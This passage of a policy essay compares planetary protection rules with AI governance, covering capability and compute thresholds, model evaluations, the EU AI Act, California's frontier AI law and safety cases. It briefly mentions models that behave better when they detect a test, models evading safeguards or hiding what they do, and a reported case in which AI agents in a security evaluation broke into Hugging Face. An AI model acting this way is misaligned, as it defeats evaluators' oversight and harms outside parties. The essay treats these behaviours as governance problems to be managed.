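Almost nobody has compared planetary protection with AI rules in detail. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and chose them mainly because influential people had already proposed borrowing from them. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

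Hatz argues that a historical comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ greatly, because it also helps to know which policies would fail for AI. One study in the review found that countries can share complex nuclear safety technology only if they trust each other, since sharing it may expose secrets. Sagan's proposal to give the Soviet Union heat-resistant batteries carried less of this risk, because a battery reveals little about the rest of a spacecraft. An AI company that shared its best safeguards might have to reveal how its model works.

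In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a legal duty to guard against human extinction by AI. They base it on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be serious and irreversible. Their reading of international law is open to dispute. Even if they are right, somebody would still have to decide which measures are appropriate, as with the general duty in Article IX.

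None of these writers makes the comparisons that follow. They are inferences from the two sets of rules.

Most of the space record is about protecting experiments, whereas the AI rules considered here are meant to prevent deaths. The closest precedents are therefore the Apollo quarantine and the rules for Martian samples. The spore limits are more useful for learning about measurement and compliance.

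### Spore limits and capability thresholds

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks in which they promise specific safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. One common threshold is the ability to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. These thresholds resemble COSPAR's mission categories more than its spore limits. A lander over the spore limit fails the standard, but developers can usually still go ahead with a model over a capability threshold if they add stronger protection.

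A threshold of this kind measures the danger more directly than a spore count does, but it is harder to apply. Two laboratories can agree on a colony count more easily than two experts can agree on what "substantial help" means. Developers also write their own thresholds and usually judge when they have crossed them. Curiosity's late change of category shows why they might be tempted to relax a threshold instead of meeting it, since reclassifying finished hardware is easier than rebuilding it.

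Lawmakers have chosen a simpler measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Like a spore count, the amount of computation is easy to compare with a limit but only loosely related to harm.

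A threshold based on training computation can go out of date faster than a spore limit, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. A very capable new model may then fall below California's threshold, although a company that has trained one model above it still has duties under the law. The law therefore requires a state department to recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether to update the definitions. COSPAR's main spore limit for Mars, by comparison, has stood since 1994.

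### Spore counts and model evaluations

Developers test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour before releasing them, but these tests can miss a danger that is present, just as a swab often finds nothing on a surface that has spores. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, 100 tests will miss it about 90 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 tests. A million uses after release would produce about 1,000 cases.

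Both methods also measure only an early step towards harm. A spore count doesn't measure whether anything will grow on Mars. An evaluation may show that a model can explain how to make a pathogen, but not whether anyone will try, whether the safeguards will hold or whether doctors could contain an outbreak. Multiplying guesses for those steps would repeat the problem COSPAR had with the probability of growth.

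Evaluations can also overstate how safe a model is, because a model that detects a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Planetary protection never faced this problem, because spores do not behave differently when sampled.

The count can also become outdated after release. Microbes on a robotic lander mostly die after launch, but users can give a model new tools that make it more capable. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights people have already downloaded, much as microbes would be hard to remove from another planet once they had started to grow there.

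### Consensus and the European rules

The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice closely parallel the Outer Space Treaty and COSPAR's policy. The Act sets broad duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and the voluntary code, published in July 2025, fills in the details. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. One that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must show compliance some other way.

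Unlike COSPAR, Europe has a regulator behind its voluntary text. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. COSPAR can only give advice, which includes reviewing particular missions when a state asks.

The code also took less than a year to write. Independent experts drafted it, and companies, academics and campaigners commented on successive versions. Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been much slower with the technical standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. They work by consensus, as COSPAR does. According to The National Law Review in July 2026, an amendment to the Act postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The unfinished standards were a large part of the reason.

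COSPAR has time to wait for consensus. Its 2026 policy came out almost two years after the Panel postponed the changes for icy worlds, and very few missions launched toward those worlds in the meantime. AI developers may release several generations of models in that time. A consensus process can work for methods that change slowly, such as incident reporting, but it is a poor way to keep a list of dangerous abilities up to date.

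### Making the case for safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and railway regulators have long used safety cases, and AI researchers have proposed that developers write one before releasing a powerful model. COSPAR (2024) has moved in the same direction, describing its revised approach as "objectives-driven and case-adapted" instead of prescriptive.

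Under the two-step test for icy worlds, a team first argues that no debris will reach a warm place in time. If it can't show that, it argues that nothing on the debris will still be alive. An AI developer could likewise argue that a model cannot cause a certain catastrophe or, failing that, that the safeguards would stop it.

The first argument is easier to check in both fields, but it will probably become harder to make. Europa's young surface already makes it very difficult for a lander team to use, and more capable models make it harder for AI developers to use. They then have to rely on the second argument, which has weaker evidence. Europa Clipper's team could at least base part of its estimate on the age of the ice and on laboratory radiation tests. Developers have no similarly settled way to calculate the chance that a capable model will evade its safeguards.

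A safety case also needs a reviewer who can reject it. COSPAR leaves that decision to the authority responsible for the mission, which may be the agency flying it. An AI company that approves its own safety case has the same conflict of interest, with more money at stake.

### Licences and California's law

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration can stop the launch of a private mission but has no contamination standard to apply. California has roughly the opposite arrangement for AI. Its law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But a developer does not need a licence, and no official has to approve a model before its release.

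California's law would deal better with some kinds of concealment. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers. Similar protection might have encouraged someone to mention the tardigrades on Beresheet, although only two people may have known about them. The reporting duty also addresses a failure at Apollo's laboratory, where staff did not report some breaches.

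The penalties are weak, however. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the law's strictest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million a year. One fine therefore costs such a company less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. Bad publicity or a lawsuit may be a stronger deterrent.

### Where the precedent is weakest

Conditions made it easy to follow planetary protection rules voluntarily. For decades only a few government agencies could reach another planet. They used public money, and good launch opportunities to Mars come only about every 26 months. No agency lost a market because it spent an extra month in the cleanroom. AI companies compete for customers and investors, and a company delayed by a month can lose its lead. The good compliance record of space agencies is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would follow a voluntary standard that slowed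 them down.

Spacecraft are also physical objects, and there are few of them. Vermeer finds that physical assets are far easier to govern than information. This suggests that AI rules will work best for data centres and advanced chips, and less well once a model is a file anyone can copy.

The difference in incentives may matter most. The biologists who asked for clean spacecraft also hoped to use the results, so they had a lasting reason to defend the rules inside the space programme. AI safety researchers can gain jobs and influence from strict rules too, but the companies that employ many of them earn money by releasing models. Those companies have a strong commercial reason to stop a model from deleting a customer's files, but a weaker one to stop it from helping a stranger build a weapon, because most of that harm would fall on other people. Viking's example suggests that companies will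 largely enforce the first kind of rule themselves, while the second will need outside enforcement.

AI rules are also now being written after an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Only the rules against catastrophic harm are still being written before any accident of the kind they are meant to prevent.

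The break-in began during a safety test. Testing a capable AI agent can cause the harm the test is meant to detect, whereas swabbing a spacecraft can at worst contaminate it while it is still on Earth. Evaluators therefore need their own containment, as Apollo's biologists did, and they should first test that containment with something harmless.

Incidents like this also show AI regulators which safeguards failed and let them compare companies' records. COSPAR has never had this kind of information, since nobody has a list of near misses on Mars. But small incidents are a limited guide to catastrophic ones. A company might fix the cause of every break-in and still have no evidence about a model capable enough to hide what it was doing. Regulators have almost as little experience of that danger as the scientists who met in Florence in 1964 had of planetary contamination.
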